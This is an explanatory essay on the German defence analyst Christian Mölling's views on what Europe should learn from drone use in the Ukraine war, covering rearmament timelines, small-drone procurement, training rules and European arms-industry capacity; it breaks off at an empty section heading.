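# Christian Mölling on the lessons of drone and AI use in the Ukraine war

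## Christian Mölling and the drone war he comments on

Christian Mölling is a German political scientist who studies armed forces, arms procurement and the defence industry. Since Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he has written and spoken about what European governments should learn from the war. His interest in drones stems from a broader worry that Europe, and Germany above all, is rearming too slowly and making too few weapons.

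### Posts and publications

Most of his papers on the war date from his years at the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), a think tank in Berlin. He became deputy director of its research institute in February 2017 and also headed its Center for Security and Defense. He held that job until 31 August 2024, according to IPQ, the DGAP's English-language magazine. He then directed the "Europe's Future" programme at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large private foundation, from September 2024 until April 2025, according to the foundation's *Christian Mölling* page. After that he began founding his own think tank in Berlin, as Table.Media's *Top of the Table 2025* reported, and named it after his 2023 DGAP project, "European Defence in a New Age", or EDINA. *Countdown to the NATO Summit in Ankara* (Maisuradze and Taylor, 2026) lists him, as of 16 June 2026, as director of EDINA and senior adviser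 at the European Policy Centre in Brussels.

Mölling began his career with an apprenticeship as a communications electronics technician at Deutsche Telekom and a year as an ambulance medic, according to the CV the DGAP published in 2019. He then earned a social science degree in Duisburg and a doctorate in Munich, and held research posts in Hamburg, Zurich and Berlin. From 2012 to 2015 he led a project that gathered open data on military capabilities for the European Defence Agency. He analyses military equipment and budgets, and has not worked as a drone engineer or a soldier. The CV says he had advised or testified to the defence ministry, Bundestag committees and NATO, as well as American and European defence companies and investment managers. Readers may want to remember the companies when he urges governments to order more weapons, though the list alone is no reason to think they shaped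 his conclusions.

His interest in threats from the air predates the war. In *A New Dimension of Air-Based Threats* (2019), Mölling, Torben Schütz and Zoe Stanley-Lockman argued that companies were developing new technology mainly for civilian markets, so state arms programmes had less and less influence over what was available. They also argued that emerging economies were putting more and more airborne weapons on the world market. The small drones used in the Ukraine war contain many commercial parts, which fits the argument about civilian technology well.

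His relevant writings on the war begin in June 2023 with *European Defense in A New Age (#EDINA)*, a survey of fifteen countries that he wrote with Sören Helmonds and Theresa Winter. A second EDINA paper, again with Helmonds, covered the arms industry. The third, *Preventing the Next War*, written with Schütz and published that November, was about how long NATO has before Russia could attack it. His book *Fragile Sicherheit* ("Fragile Security") also came out in 2023. In April 2024 he and Schütz published a memo on industrial policy, *Eine Industriepolitik für die Rüstung*. The European Policy Centre lists a February 2026 op-ed by him in *Der Spiegel* against German nuclear weapons, and he and Schütz contributed a short piece on a "plan B for NATO" to the Ankara collection. He has also given interviews throughout this period.

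These texts differ in how well they serve as evidence. The November 2023 paper bases its estimate of Russian rearmament on public sources and on interviews with intelligence services and with planners in NATO and the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. These interviewees know things that outsiders don't, but outsiders can't check what they said. Mölling and Schütz cite field reports on the fighting by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London. Mölling warns in the book's first chapter that it is not a specialist work, admits that he repeats himself, sometimes at length, and asks readers to treat his proposals as prompts for debate. The 2024 memo and the 2026 NATO piece are policy arguments. Interviews show what he thought on a given day, so they are useful for tracing his views but are weak evidence about the front.

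### What the drones do

NATO sorts drones by take-off weight into class I (below 150 kilograms), class II (150 to 600 kilograms) and class III (over 600 kilograms). ELNET (2026), a group that promotes ties between Europe and Israel, puts most FPV drones in the "mini" category, at the light end of the scale. However, weight is a poor guide to a drone's task, which matters more for the arguments in this field.

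A small reconnaissance drone is usually a quadcopter with a good camera, often an ordinary consumer model. It hovers over or behind enemy positions, sends live video to its operator and returns to be used again. By 2023, demand for these drones was so great that when the German analyst Nico Lange asked a Ukrainian commander how Europe could help, the commander told him to buy up every commercial drone in the world. Lange thought the request was perfectly reasonable (*Zeitenwende Blind Spot*, 2023).

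FPV stands for "first-person view". The pilot wears goggles that show the picture from the drone's nose camera and steers the drone, which carries an explosive charge, into a vehicle, a dugout or a person. Most FPV drones fly only once. This makes them more like shells than aircraft, except that the pilot can follow a moving target, fly around a wall, or break off the attack and choose another target.

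Long-range attack drones look more like small aeroplanes. They fly a programmed route of hundreds of kilometres to a fixed target such as a refinery or power station, and most need no pilot on the way. Ukraine uses them against airbases and energy plants deep inside Russia. *Empowering Ukraine*, a July 2026 collection from the EU's security think tank, EUISS, describes the strikes on energy plants as a rising cost to the Russian economy. It also describes the FP-1 "mothership", a long-range drone that releases smaller quadcopters near the target, so the categories already overlap.

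Reconnaissance quadcopters and ordinary FPV drones share a weakness, which is the radio link. The pilot's commands travel to the drone on one radio signal, and the video comes back on another. Jamming means flooding the frequency with noise until the receiver can no longer pick out the real signal. Distance decides a great deal here, because in open air the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. For two transmitters with similar aerials, the advantage of the jammer at the drone's receiver is roughly

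(jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (pilot's distance ÷ jammer's distance)².

If the pilot is five kilometres from the drone and a jammer on a tank is 500 metres from it, the jammer's noise reaches the drone a hundred times stronger than the pilot's commands when both transmit at equal power. A commercial quadcopter that loses its link may hover or fly home by satellite navigation, while a simple FPV drone will generally crash or miss. Jamming the video is a separate task, because the noise has to be strong enough at the pilot's receiver.

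A long-range drone flying a programmed route has no link to a pilot that defenders could cut, so they target its satellite navigation. They either jam the signal or send a false one that leads the drone off course ("spoofing"). Jamming and spoofing are both part of electronic warfare, which also includes locating the enemy's transmitters and protecting one's own.

A fibre-optic drone avoids radio jamming because its commands and video travel through a thin glass cable that it unrolls behind it. The cable adds weight and can snag or break. Kiorri (2026) writes in *Drone tech evolves every 3-6 months, leaving Europe buying outpaced systems* that such drones were still something of a novelty in 2024, and that by 2025 Russia was making at least 6,000 a month of a single model. The speed of that change is a large part of what worries Mölling and others.

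### From seeing a target to striking it

Cheap airborne explosives would matter less without the software and data links behind them. Soldiers call the sequence from detection to impact the strike chain. In the Ankara collection, Chris Kremidas-Courtney breaks it down into sensing, merging intelligence, deciding and firing. Kremidas-Courtney writes about missiles that reach deep into Russia, but the same steps apply to a mortar two kilometres behind the trench.

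When artillery works without drones, a forward observer spots a vehicle, works out its position on a map and reports it by radio. Someone at headquarters compares the report with others, decides whether the target is worth the shells and finds a battery in range. The guns fire, the observer reports where the rounds fell, and the crew corrects its aim. Each handover takes time, during which the vehicle may drive off.

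A drone sends its video straight to the command post. Software uses the camera's position and angle to calculate the target's coordinates and places the target on a digital map that several units share. An officer can then see which gun or drone team is closest and assign it the target with a few clicks. Image-recognition programs, the most common use of AI at this stage, mark likely vehicles in the video so that analysts don't have to watch all of it. The same drone stays to show where the shell lands. FPV drones shorten the process further because the camera that finds the target is mounted on the weapon.

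In its analysis of the war, the Munich Security Conference argued that the importance of drones in Ukraine depends on data connectivity. If jamming or a software fault breaks the connection, the video stays with the pilot and the old delays return. Mölling also stresses connectivity in his latest text, in which he and Schütz say they want European forces to make their digital systems, including those for intelligence, command, communications and targeting, work together quickly.

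Ukraine built much of its software during the war. Lange, a former chief of staff at the German defence ministry, wrote in 2023 that what Ukraine had achieved in ten months would probably take Germany ten years and cost at least ten times as much. This was a guess, but Lange had seen German procurement up close.

### How many drones

Before the invasion, no European military fielded more than 2,000 drones, according to Kiorri, who puts Ukraine's output at 2.2 million in 2024 and 4.5 million in 2025. United24 Media's *Why Europe Can't Really Rearm Without Ukraine's Experience* gives a lower figure for 2025, 4 million, up from 2,000 in 2022. It also reports that more than 7 million are planned for 2026. United24 is a Ukrainian state-backed outlet with an interest in reporting large numbers, but an outside estimate is similar. In RUSI's *The Dronization of War*, Robert Tollast puts Ukraine's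 supply at about 9,000 drones of all kinds a day, or some 3.3 million a year.

The totals combine quadcopters that last a week with aircraft that can reach a refinery a thousand kilometres away. They count drones produced and don't measure how many hit a target, but they do show the scale of consumption. Kiorri writes that the two armies together use up as many as seven million drones a year. No European force had planned for anything like that, and Tollast doubts that NATO's European members could match Ukraine's output in the foreseeable future without Chinese materials and parts.

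### Germany in 2022

On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Chancellor Olaf Scholz told the Bundestag that the attack marked a *Zeitenwende*, a turning point in history. The word soon came to mean the change in German defence policy that he announced in the same speech. The main measure was a €100 billion special fund for the Bundeswehr. The government would borrow the money outside the normal budget, and parliament amended the constitution that summer to exempt the fund from the country's strict debt limit. Scholz also promised to spend more than two per cent of economic output on defence each year.

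The money went to armed forces that Germany had shaped for missions abroad. Juraj Majcin writes in the Ankara collection that after the Cold War, European governments bought equipment mainly to keep up minimum capabilities and to support such missions. For Germany that meant Afghanistan, and later Mali. Such a mission needs a few thousand well-protected and well-supplied soldiers at a time, and the army can borrow their vehicles and radios from units at home. It does not need large stocks of ammunition, and the opponent has no air force. Nearly all of these conditions are reversed when defending NATO territory against Russia.

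The habit weakened Germany's air defence. The Gepard, a tank-like vehicle with two rapid-firing anti-aircraft guns, left German service in 2012 because nobody expected to need it. Germany gave Gepards to Ukraine in 2022, where, according to the Munich Security Conference, they proved an effective and fairly cheap defence against attack drones. In the first week of 2023, Ukraine shot down around 80 aircraft and drones near Kyiv, with many of the hits credited to Gepards. The price matters because, by Lange's figures, a Patriot missile costs about $4 million, 80 to 200 times as much as the $20,000 to $50,000 attack drones it may have to stop.

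Germany argued for years about whether to have armed drones at all, and Lange writes that it was already years behind by the time it decided to buy some. Lange's larger fear in 2023 was that the new money would buy what the Bundeswehr had lacked ten years earlier, large and complex systems that would be obsolete on arrival. The fund's early purchases, including American F-35 fighters and Chinook transport helicopters, did not show whether Lange was right, since a country can need both jets and cheap drones, but they were big platforms with long delivery times.

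In *Fragile Sicherheit*, Mölling writes that Germany spent thirty years forming its own picture of the world without checking it against reality. Even after the shock of 2022, he writes, it had no solid plan for what being able to defend itself means or how to get there. He says his own basic trust in Europe's stability lasted until Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. A DGAP paper on the defence budget that he wrote with Schütz and Helmonds is subtitled "A Repeat of the Past Instead of a New Era". The fund had provided the money, at least for a few years, but for Mölling it was harder to decide what kind of force to build with it, and by when.

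## Speed, quantity and small drones for the armed forces

Mölling gave his fullest answer to both questions in *Preventing the Next War*, his November 2023 paper with Schütz. The paper starts from how long Russia needs to rearm rather than from Germany's budget. Mölling and Schütz expect Russia to need six to ten years to rebuild its forces enough to dare to attack NATO. They want NATO to be ready at least a year earlier, so that the Kremlin has time to notice and drop the idea. That gives NATO five to nine years from the end of intense fighting in Ukraine.

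### How long Russia needs

By late 2023 the Russian army had lost a great many soldiers and vehicles, but the rest of the armed forces were in better shape. Mölling and Schütz put the air force's equipment losses at 10 to 15 per cent and judged every fleet except the Black Sea Fleet ready for use. Russia could train about 280,000 recruits a year, or nearly 1.7 million in six years and 2.8 million in ten. Its factories had also raised output in some areas. Once the fighting stopped, new tanks could bring units up to strength instead of replacing losses.

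These figures make a recovery plausible, but the number six doesn't follow from them. The recruit total includes everyone who passes through training, even those who later go home or die, and recruits can't replace experienced officers. Mölling and Schütz base the range on their interviews and on public reports, such as one from Estonia's foreign intelligence service in January 2023. They show no calculation of a date from factory output.

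Later assessments support Mölling's concern about a Russian attack more than his estimate of when it could come. The Bundesministerium der Verteidigung, in its *Gesamtkonzeption militärische Verteidigung* (2026), which contains Germany's first military strategy, warns that Russia is creating the conditions for an attack on NATO states, but its published chapter on the threat gives no year. Sweijs, Feldhusen and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons That Transfer*, a study for the Dutch army, note that Russia has adapted its forces while fighting. They write that NATO would face the Russian army of 2026, 2030 or 2035, not the one that invaded Ukraine in 2022. If they are right, Russia is doing part of the rebuilding before the ceasefire from which Mölling counts, and his six years may be too long. Heavy losses at the front slow that rebuilding, but nobody outside the intelligence services can say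 by how much.

The lower end of the range is also worth taking seriously because Russia only has to believe that an attack, for instance on the Baltic states, would succeed. That depends on who would come to their aid. Mölling and Schütz already feared in 2023 that the United States might do less for Europe. According to the "plan B" piece in Maisuradze and Taylor's Ankara collection, the American share of NATO's combat power will fall to around half from 2027, and perhaps lower. Taylor adds that the Pentagon is cutting its brigade combat teams in Europe from four to three. With less American help for Europe, a smaller Russian force might be enough.

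Mölling and Schütz take Russia's hostile intent as given, because NATO can do little to change it. They point to Vladimir Putin's refusal to accept the borders drawn after the Soviet collapse, and to his wars in Chechnya, Georgia and Ukraine. A reader who doubts that Putin would risk war with a nuclear-armed alliance can still accept the deadline as a precaution, but will probably want to spend less on meeting it.

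The one-year margin is also a judgement. A margin makes sense because, if troops and weapons arrive just before Russia is ready, the Kremlin may not take them into account and may go to war on an outdated picture of its enemy. If anything, the margin should be longer, because a year is not long for spies to see the change, report it and persuade a leader who misjudged Ukraine so badly in 2022.

### Counting the delivery years

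Mölling and Schütz estimate that a new production line for tanks or missiles takes at least two years to set up. The time left for deliveries is therefore:

delivery years = Russia's rebuilding time − 1 year's margin − 2 years' set-up − delay in ordering

| Russia rebuilds in | NATO must be ready after | Deliveries if governments order at once | Deliveries if they wait two years |
|---|---|---|---|
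| 6 years | 5 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| 10 years | 9 years | 7 years | 5 years |

In the six-year case, a two-year delay reduces deliveries by two thirds. A factory that makes 100 armoured vehicles a year would deliver 300 if governments ordered on the day of the ceasefire, but only 100 if they waited two years. To deliver 300 despite the delay, it would need three times the capacity.

Even the three years may be optimistic, since larger military units also take at least two years to establish, according to Mölling and Schütz. If an army waits for its vehicles before it forms the unit, only vehicles that arrive by the end of year three will have a trained unit to use them by year five. That leaves one useful year of deliveries if the army orders promptly, and none if it orders late. Armies can reduce this delay by training on older vehicles in the meantime, if they still have some.

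Every year of orders before a ceasefire adds a year of deliveries, so Mölling and Schütz wanted NATO to use the time while Ukraine was still fighting. They also wanted it to give Ukraine enough support to defeat Russia on Ukrainian soil, without neglecting NATO's own forces. The fighting was still going on in September 2026. If it had stopped that month, NATO's deadline would have fallen between September 2031 and September 2035. Germany aims to have Europe's strongest conventional army by 2039, according to *The Federal Republic’s new military strategy* (2026). That is later than both dates, although an army can be good enough to deter Russia well before it is the strongest in Europe. Defence minister Boris Pistorius has promised better defences and more staying power in the short term, and technological superiority only in the long term.

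Mölling and Schütz set out five paths for NATO and rated the risk of war for each. If Europe invested heavily within two years ("better safe than sorry"), they rated the risk very low. If NATO planned for the ten-year case ("play with fire"), they rated it medium to high, because Russia might be quicker. If governments waited until they could see Russia rearming ("boiling frog"), they rated it very high, and thought Moscow might attack early to get ahead of NATO's build-up. These ratings are opinions, since they had no way to measure the risk. They acknowledged that the slow paths are attractive because several governments share the bill and companies can keep their production plans.

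### Proven weapons first

Because there are so few years for delivery, Mölling and Schütz tell the Bundeswehr to put quantity over quality by buying proven weapons that industry can make quickly and in large numbers. They judge that existing systems are generally good enough against Russia, which relies more on mass production than on high technology. Engineers should keep improving these weapons, but in small steps, because an army that needs tanks in five years cannot wait for a completely new model.

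Germany was planning that with France. The Main Ground Combat System (MGCS) is a project for a new generation of tank, and the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), in which Spain also takes part, is to produce a combat aircraft that flies alongside drones. In 2023 Mölling and Schütz expected production of both to start between 2035 and 2038. They did not ask Germany to cancel either project. They argued that small improvements to existing weapons would buy time for the big projects and give Germany something to fall back on if those failed.

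Germany is following this advice with its new brigade in Lithuania. Urbancik and Müller report in *From tanks to drones* that the brigade is due to receive several thousand attack drones and 123 Leopard 2A8 tanks by 2027. The 2A8 is the latest version of a tank that entered service in 1979.

But it isn't obvious that a tank counts as proven in this war. Dmytro Zhluktenko, who analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told German journalists in 2026 that he had seen one tank on the battlefield in the past year. In 2023 the Munich Security Conference called tanks and artillery the backbone of territorial defence, but warned that Europe could fall further behind in innovation if it concentrated on restocking heavy equipment. Its analysts saw a dilemma because Europe had to prepare for a war of mass and attrition and for a war of cheap drones and data at the same time. A slogan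 that puts quantity first gives no guidance on how to divide purchases between heavy equipment and drones.

A war between NATO and Russia might also look different. Sweijs and colleagues expect the airspace to be more contested and NATO's brigades to fight under working division and corps headquarters. The danger of nuclear escalation would probably restrain both sides. Sweijs and colleagues also note other analysts' finding that new weapons often look more decisive during a war than afterwards. Still, they don't think NATO can ignore drones. They expect small reconnaissance drones to be just as dense over a future battlefield, because they are cheap, widely spread among the troops and usable without control of the air.

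Mölling's best reply is that much of what he wants to buy suits almost any war. He and Schütz give priority to ammunition, spare parts and logistics, which an army needs whether drones or forward observers find targets for its guns. The list also includes small drones, so his case for quantity over quality covers new technology as well as old. The reply is weaker on armoured vehicles and air defence, where cheap drones may have changed what counts as good enough. The old Gepard was good enough in Ukraine. But soldiers told Henning Otte, the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, that the Bundeswehr's KZO and LUNA reconnaissance drones were out of date when they entered service.

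The German defence ministry has since tried to combine the two aims. It writes in its 2026 strategy that quantity is cheap to create and becomes a quality of its own. It wants a mix of high technology, existing weapons and cheap mass-produced systems, so that Germany doesn't use up its few advanced weapons against swarms of cheap ones. This is close to Mölling's position but leaves more room for new technology. The ministry has accepted the case for mass but hasn't quite settled how far to rely on it. In the strategy's foreword, General Carsten Breuer, Germany's top soldier, writes that strength lies in the quality of capabilities, not in the number of tanks, aircraft, ships or people.

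### Small drones as the quick purchase

*Preventing the Next War* mentions small drones in half a sentence, as an example of equipment that the Bundeswehr can field rapidly and that would raise its fighting power at once. Mölling and Schütz don't say how many to buy, who should fly them or what the army should give up in return. The appeal of small drones in their plan is speed, because drones made largely from commercial parts can reach the troops while a tank factory is still installing its machines.

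The Czech Republic had already made this choice in May 2023, when it cancelled an order for three large Israeli Heron 1 drones and announced that it would buy two hundred small reconnaissance drones instead, the Munich Security Conference reported. The Eurodrone, a much larger aircraft that several European states are developing together, was not due before 2029, and the French Senate had criticised it as too heavy and too expensive.

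Zhluktenko said that armies could buy drones at the last moment, because the technology keeps changing. His deputy commander, Captain Oleksandr Voitko, disagreed. He told Urbancik and Müller that bullets are simple to make too, but nobody puts off making them until the last moment, since nobody knows when that will be. Voitko's argument is stronger, at least for a first stock. Models do go out of date in storage, but an army with no drones can't train pilots, and Voitko considers the number of trained pilots as important as the number of drones.

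In *Drohnenkriegsführung im Ukrainekrieg* (2025), Capaul reaches a conclusion about drones similar to Mölling's argument about small improvements. He suggests that Western forces start early and build up their drone capability step by step, and advises against trying to skip ahead to a later generation.

### Drones over the training ground

Mölling and Schütz drew their training lesson from the Ukrainian soldiers learning to fight on German exercise grounds. German rules restricted or banned things these soldiers would do every day at the front, such as digging trenches or flying tactical drones over exercising troops. Mölling and Schütz called for a moratorium on all such rules except those essential to protect life and limb.

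Soldiers who have never had a drone above them don't learn how easily it finds a parked vehicle or how much their radio signals reveal, and this is hard to teach with slides. Sweijs and colleagues write that movement near the Ukrainian front is effectively impossible by day and very risky at night. They want armies to routinely practise deception and control their radio emissions.

German rules also affected larger drones. In heise online's *Heron TP drone*, Fabian Hinz of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) says the bureaucratic obstacles to flying military drones inside Germany could be severe. Until then, the Bundeswehr had used such drones only abroad.

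But the proposed test doesn't settle Mölling and Schütz's own example. A quadcopter that loses power above a platoon can injure someone, so a safety officer could defend a ban on flying over troops as a rule that protects life and limb. The sensible reading of the test is that the army should weigh this small risk in training against a much larger one in war, though Mölling and Schütz leave that weighing to others. The army could reduce the training risk by, for example, flying only light models and making everyone below wear a helmet.

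### His later comments and the Bundeswehr's record

Mölling's 2019 paper on airborne threats, *Die neue Qualität von luftbasierten Bedrohungen*, called for new military defence systems for Germany, the EU and NATO. Six years later, after Russian drones had entered the airspace of several NATO countries, DW's *How Germany plans to fix its drone problem* (2025) reported that Pistorius had admitted Germany was "really behind" on drone defence.

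After the invasion, Mölling's papers turned to budgets and industry, and the November 2023 paper added small drones and training rules. The article he wrote in early 2025 with Claudia Major, then head of security research at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), does not mention drones. It was part of Table.Media's *Die Zukunft der Zeitenwende*. Major and Mölling complain that Germans treat the *Zeitenwende* as a national repair job for the Bundeswehr. They set Germany three tasks: to keep up its contribution to NATO after the special fund runs out, to help turn Ukraine into a provider of security, and to become a country that others can work with. They write that Germany was too slow on the first two and was going backwards on cooperation, as relations with France were at a low point and a fresh start with Poland had been wasted.

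This matters for his case for speed, because European countries can only field NATO's large formations together. A German brigade with excellent drones is of limited use if its neighbours can't receive the pictures. By 2026 his public writing had moved on to American reliability and nuclear weapons. He has left most of the detail of how units should organise and fight with drones to others.

The Bundeswehr has acted on the training lesson. In February 2026 the German and Ukrainian defence ministries agreed that Ukrainian soldiers would help train German troops. The agreement followed an exercise in Estonia that, as Table.Media's *Drone combat* (2026) put it, held unpleasant surprises for Western armies. Ukrainians with combat experience have since taught at the German army's schools for armoured troops, engineers and unmanned systems. Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, who heads the army,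 said in an interview that basic training now includes an introductory drone course and that everyone must learn it.

At an exercise in Lithuania in 2026, soldiers flew drones and built their own cages to protect vehicles against them. One tank commander told Urbancik, in *Rethinking drone warfare*, that he had never flown a drone before and learned how it worked in three minutes. The controls seem easy to learn, but hitting a moving vehicle under jamming takes far more practice, and it is not encouraging that he was flying his first drone more than four years into the war.

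The army is also testing a system that uses AI to link reconnaissance drones to attack drones. According to Spartanat (2026), a military news site, the system hit still and moving targets at the Ohrdruf training area in April and is on schedule to reach the Lithuania brigade in 2027. Germany would then have drones inside a combat brigade four years after Mölling and Schütz asked for them. The Netherlands is going further by recruiting 1,000 to 1,200 people for drone and counter-drone units across all its combat formations.

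Money is no longer the main obstacle. German defence spending came to €86 billion in 2025, with €108 billion planned for 2026, according to OSW (2026), a think tank in Warsaw. Otte has told the Bundeswehr that it can't keep blaming a lack of funds, and criticises its procurement as too bureaucratic. EUISS's *Rebuilding deterrence* (2026) finds that European procurement more broadly has yet to adapt fully to the war.

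Voitko criticises what Germany buys. He told Urbancik and Müller in May 2026 that the Bundeswehr had some advanced reconnaissance and attack drones, though too few, but lacked FPV drones and drones that drop explosives. He credits those two types with 80 per cent of Russian infantry losses. Voitko serves in a drone regiment and has reason to rate its weapons highly, so the figure should be treated with some caution. Even so, the types he finds missing are among the cheapest and quickest to buy, which is why Mölling and Schütz recommended small drones. Frank Sauer, a German security expert, thinks the Bundeswehr can close the technology gap, though at much higher prices per drone. He is more worried that it is learning new tactics too slowly.

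## Producing weapons at scale

Mölling argued in the first two EDINA reports, from June and October 2023, that European industry could not make nearly enough weapons for a large war.

### Asking experts in each country

For the June report, the DGAP and the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal FDP, invited experts from fifteen countries to a workshop in January 2023. The experts wrote country reports beforehand, answering the same questions on threats, military plans, industry and cooperation, and could revise them after the discussion. Helmonds and colleagues chose countries of varied size and location, deliberately including some that Western European debates tend to overlook.

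Mölling and Hellmonds (2023) used the same procedure in *Security, Industry, and the Lost European Vision (#EDINA II)*, with workshops in May and July. The DGAP spells the co-author's name differently in the two reports. This time the experts had to describe their country's five to seven leading arms companies, including revenue, workforce and main projects, and judge how imports, exports and foreign competition affected the industry's ability to deliver.

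Relying on local experts works well for learning what governments and companies want, since these experts follow debates that outsiders miss. It is less reliable for judging production capacity, because an expert can report that a country's ammunition plants are too small, but only someone who inspects them can say how fast they could grow. Mölling and Hellmonds also classify the Swedish and Dutch industries, although their report has no chapter on either country.

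### Why the factories could not expand

During the decades of missions abroad, many companies switched to building complex, expensive weapons in small numbers, and the financial crisis brought further cuts. According to Hellmonds and colleagues, even Germany lost some of its production capacity, and only Britain and France kept almost the full range. Mölling and Hellmonds note that the companies earned high profits despite low defence spending, but lost the ability to raise output for a war.

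Mergers contributed to this. Before 2022, European officials tended to welcome them because they removed overcapacity, and an idle production line looks like waste in peacetime. Mölling and Hellmonds conclude that Europe probably needs some idle capacity. The state's interests therefore differ from those of companies, which make the most money when their plants run at full capacity.

Many large producers still hesitated to increase production after the invasion, partly because governments gave mixed signals about how long the extra money would last. In France, President Emmanuel Macron announced a "war economy", but no new procurement programmes followed, so industry was reluctant to expand.

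Suppose a new production line for shells costs €50 million and the company earns €500 on each shell. It must sell 100,000 shells to recover its investment. If the government orders all 100,000 at once, the company can start building. But if it orders only 20,000 and parliament decides each year whether to buy more, the company can count on recovering only a fifth of its investment, so it might wait. Mölling and Hellmonds list Germany, Italy and Spain among the major producers without multi-year budget allocations.

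Even a company with a full order book can run out of parts. Price pressure had led European manufacturers to import raw materials, alloys and components such as semiconductors, mostly from Asia. They also relied on customers outside the EU and NATO to maintain their production lines and skills. European governments can replace those customers fairly quickly by spending more, but replacing an Asian chip or magnet supplier takes much longer.

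Hüther, in *The costly search for defense capabilities*, cites figures from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI showing that the revenues of 26 European arms companies rose by 13 per cent in 2024, against 3.8 per cent for 39 American ones. Higher prices also raise revenue, so we cannot infer from these figures how many more weapons the companies made. In June 2026 Majcin wrote in Maisuradze and Taylor's Ankara collection that Europe had still not created the economies of scale it would need to sustain a major war.

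### Security of supply

Mölling's aim for the industry is security of supply. In their April 2024 memo, Mölling and Schütz define this as a steady and sufficient flow of equipment and services to the armed forces over the long term, in peace and in war. Helmonds and colleagues distinguish political risks to supply, such as another state blocking a delivery, from industrial risks, such as a company discontinuing a product.

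This differs from national self-sufficiency, which means making everything at home. A drone that a German company assembles from Chinese motors and chips counts as a German product, but the Chinese government could stop its production. An army that buys from two dependable allies and keeps a large stock of spare parts may be safer, even without its own factories. Mölling and Schütz write that Germany, like most countries, secures its supplies through both national and international industry.

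In 2023 governments wanted more security of supply at home but disagreed about what that required. Some had ammunition and maintenance in mind, while others meant components or entire weapons. For a small country, focusing on ammunition and maintenance makes more sense, because its army will need shells and repairs from the first days of a war and the country could never build its own fighter aircraft.

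### Four groups of arms industries

Mölling and Hellmonds divide Europe's national arms industries into four groups.

| Group | Countries they name | What the industries do |
|---|---|---|
| Core | France, Germany, Italy, Spain, United Kingdom | Make almost every kind of weapon and lead the big joint programmes |
| Traditional mid-sized | Sweden, Norway, Netherlands, Greece | Take part in joint programmes, seldom lead them, and their countries import a lot |
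| Rising stars | Poland, Türkiye and, by some measures, Hungary | Grow quickly and acquire new technology |
| Periphery | Romania, Lithuania, Estonia, Bulgaria | Mostly make components and maintain equipment |

The groups also help explain why Europeans struggle to buy weapons together. Governments in the core and mid-sized groups give their own companies' interests at least as much weight as military need. Central and eastern European governments care more about getting equipment soon, and they often buy American because they want to keep the United States as their protector. They also gain little from the big European projects. Germany and France turned down Poland's request to join their MGCS tank project, and Poland has ordered K2 tanks from South Korea.

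Türkiye is the clearest example of a rising producer. High defence spending at home allowed its companies to modernise, and Mölling and Hellmonds credit them with a leading position in the drone market. They write that Bayraktar drones had proved their worth in several wars, including the one in Ukraine. But the best-known model, the TB2, weighs about 700 kilograms at take-off and returns after firing guided munitions, so its success is weak evidence that Turkish companies could make small FPV drones by the million.

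Mölling and Hellmonds asked whether Europe should treat Türkiye as a partner or a competitor, but did not answer. Akkoyun and Hildebrand (2026) argue in *NATO in the age of drones* that Germany should seek a strategic partnership with Türkiye on drone development. Turkish firms already produce aircraft, missiles and naval systems with European partners, according to the Istanbul Policy Center (2026). A Turkish supplier would reduce the industrial risk for Germany, but Ankara could still block a delivery in a dispute.

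### Orders, credit and a pool of equipment

By April 2024 Mölling was focusing on remedies for Germany. In the memo, he and Schütz argue that time now matters more than quality or cost, and they want Germany ready to play its part in NATO by 2030. They identify two rules from more peaceful years that slowed industry down. One requires the state to keep renegotiating arms prices on the market, which makes it harder to secure long-term supplies. The other forbids companies to make weapons for stock.

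Companies therefore needed a contract before they could start production or invest in it. But the 2024 defence budget was already overcommitted, and Mölling and Schütz thought this ruled out new contracts that year. Without contracts, price offers expire, suppliers leave, and a company may close a plant or use it for another customer. A government that has money again two years later must pay to rebuild some of the lost capacity.

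Large early orders are the most direct solution, because they let a company plan years ahead. Mölling and Schütz also suggest state guarantees. A bank will lend more readily for a new factory if the government promises to repay the loan when the company cannot. Mölling and Hellmonds had gone further in 2023, calling for legal requirements to maintain spare industrial capacity and ammunition reserves, similar to Cold War arrangements.

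The memo also calls for temporarily loosening the rules on arms production, in proportion to the need. Mölling and Schütz want either exemptions from EU rules on chemicals and on environmental and social standards, or longer deadlines for meeting them. They cite the US Defense Production Act and Finland's partnerships with industry as models. The time limit is important because some of these rules protect people who work with explosives and toxic materials, and a longer deadline at least still requires companies to provide that protection eventually.

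Mölling and Schütz also propose that the EU own military equipment and lend it to member states. The EU could then place one large order in place of several small national ones, and countries could borrow vehicles they could not afford to buy. They also suggest that the EU develop vehicles to a minimum European standard at a fixed price. Mölling and Hellmonds had proposed a market where countries could buy used and modernised equipment, which smaller countries were asking for. These ideas suit trucks and armoured vehicles much better than FPV drones, which cannot be returned after use. A shared pool would also need a rule for who gets the equipment first in a crisis, when every member will want it, and the memo does not include one.

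### Who decides and who pays

Mölling and Schütz think these measures will work only if the German government names its priorities, coordinates its policies and provides enough money. They complained that it was not using its industrial, export and cooperation policies together at the time. One ministry can refuse an export licence that would keep a production line open while another ministry is counting on that line in case of war. They propose either an armaments coordinator with executive powers across the ministries, under parliamentary control, or a single ministry in charge of everything.

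They also want the federal government, the states and the parliaments to agree on a "security decade", a ten-year commitment that would outlast any one government. This would partly solve the shell maker's problem. But a future parliament could still drop the commitment, so a signed contract protects the company better than a political promise.

The memo explains how to set priorities better than it explains what they should be. Mölling and Schütz do not list the weapons that Germany should put first, apart from proven systems that industry can make in large numbers, and they do not say how much money would be enough. The German defence budget has grown enormously since then, so priorities and coordination are now the more urgent part of their advice. NATO is trying something similar on a larger scale. Oana Lungescu, a former NATO spokesperson, writes in Maisuradze and Taylor's collection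 that the alliance is adding up its members' needs to give industry a clearer signal, and looking at how car makers and other civilian industries could produce for defence.

The memo's position on exports is in tension with the EDINA reports, in which Mölling and Hellmonds counted dependence on customers outside the EU and NATO as a weakness. In the memo, Mölling and Schütz want German companies to sell more abroad to help pay for extra capacity. The two positions are compatible if the government can redirect a plant to its own needs in a war. If the export contracts don't allow that, a factory that Germany helped to build will be filling foreign orders when Germany needs the weapons.

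### The cost of buying off the shelf

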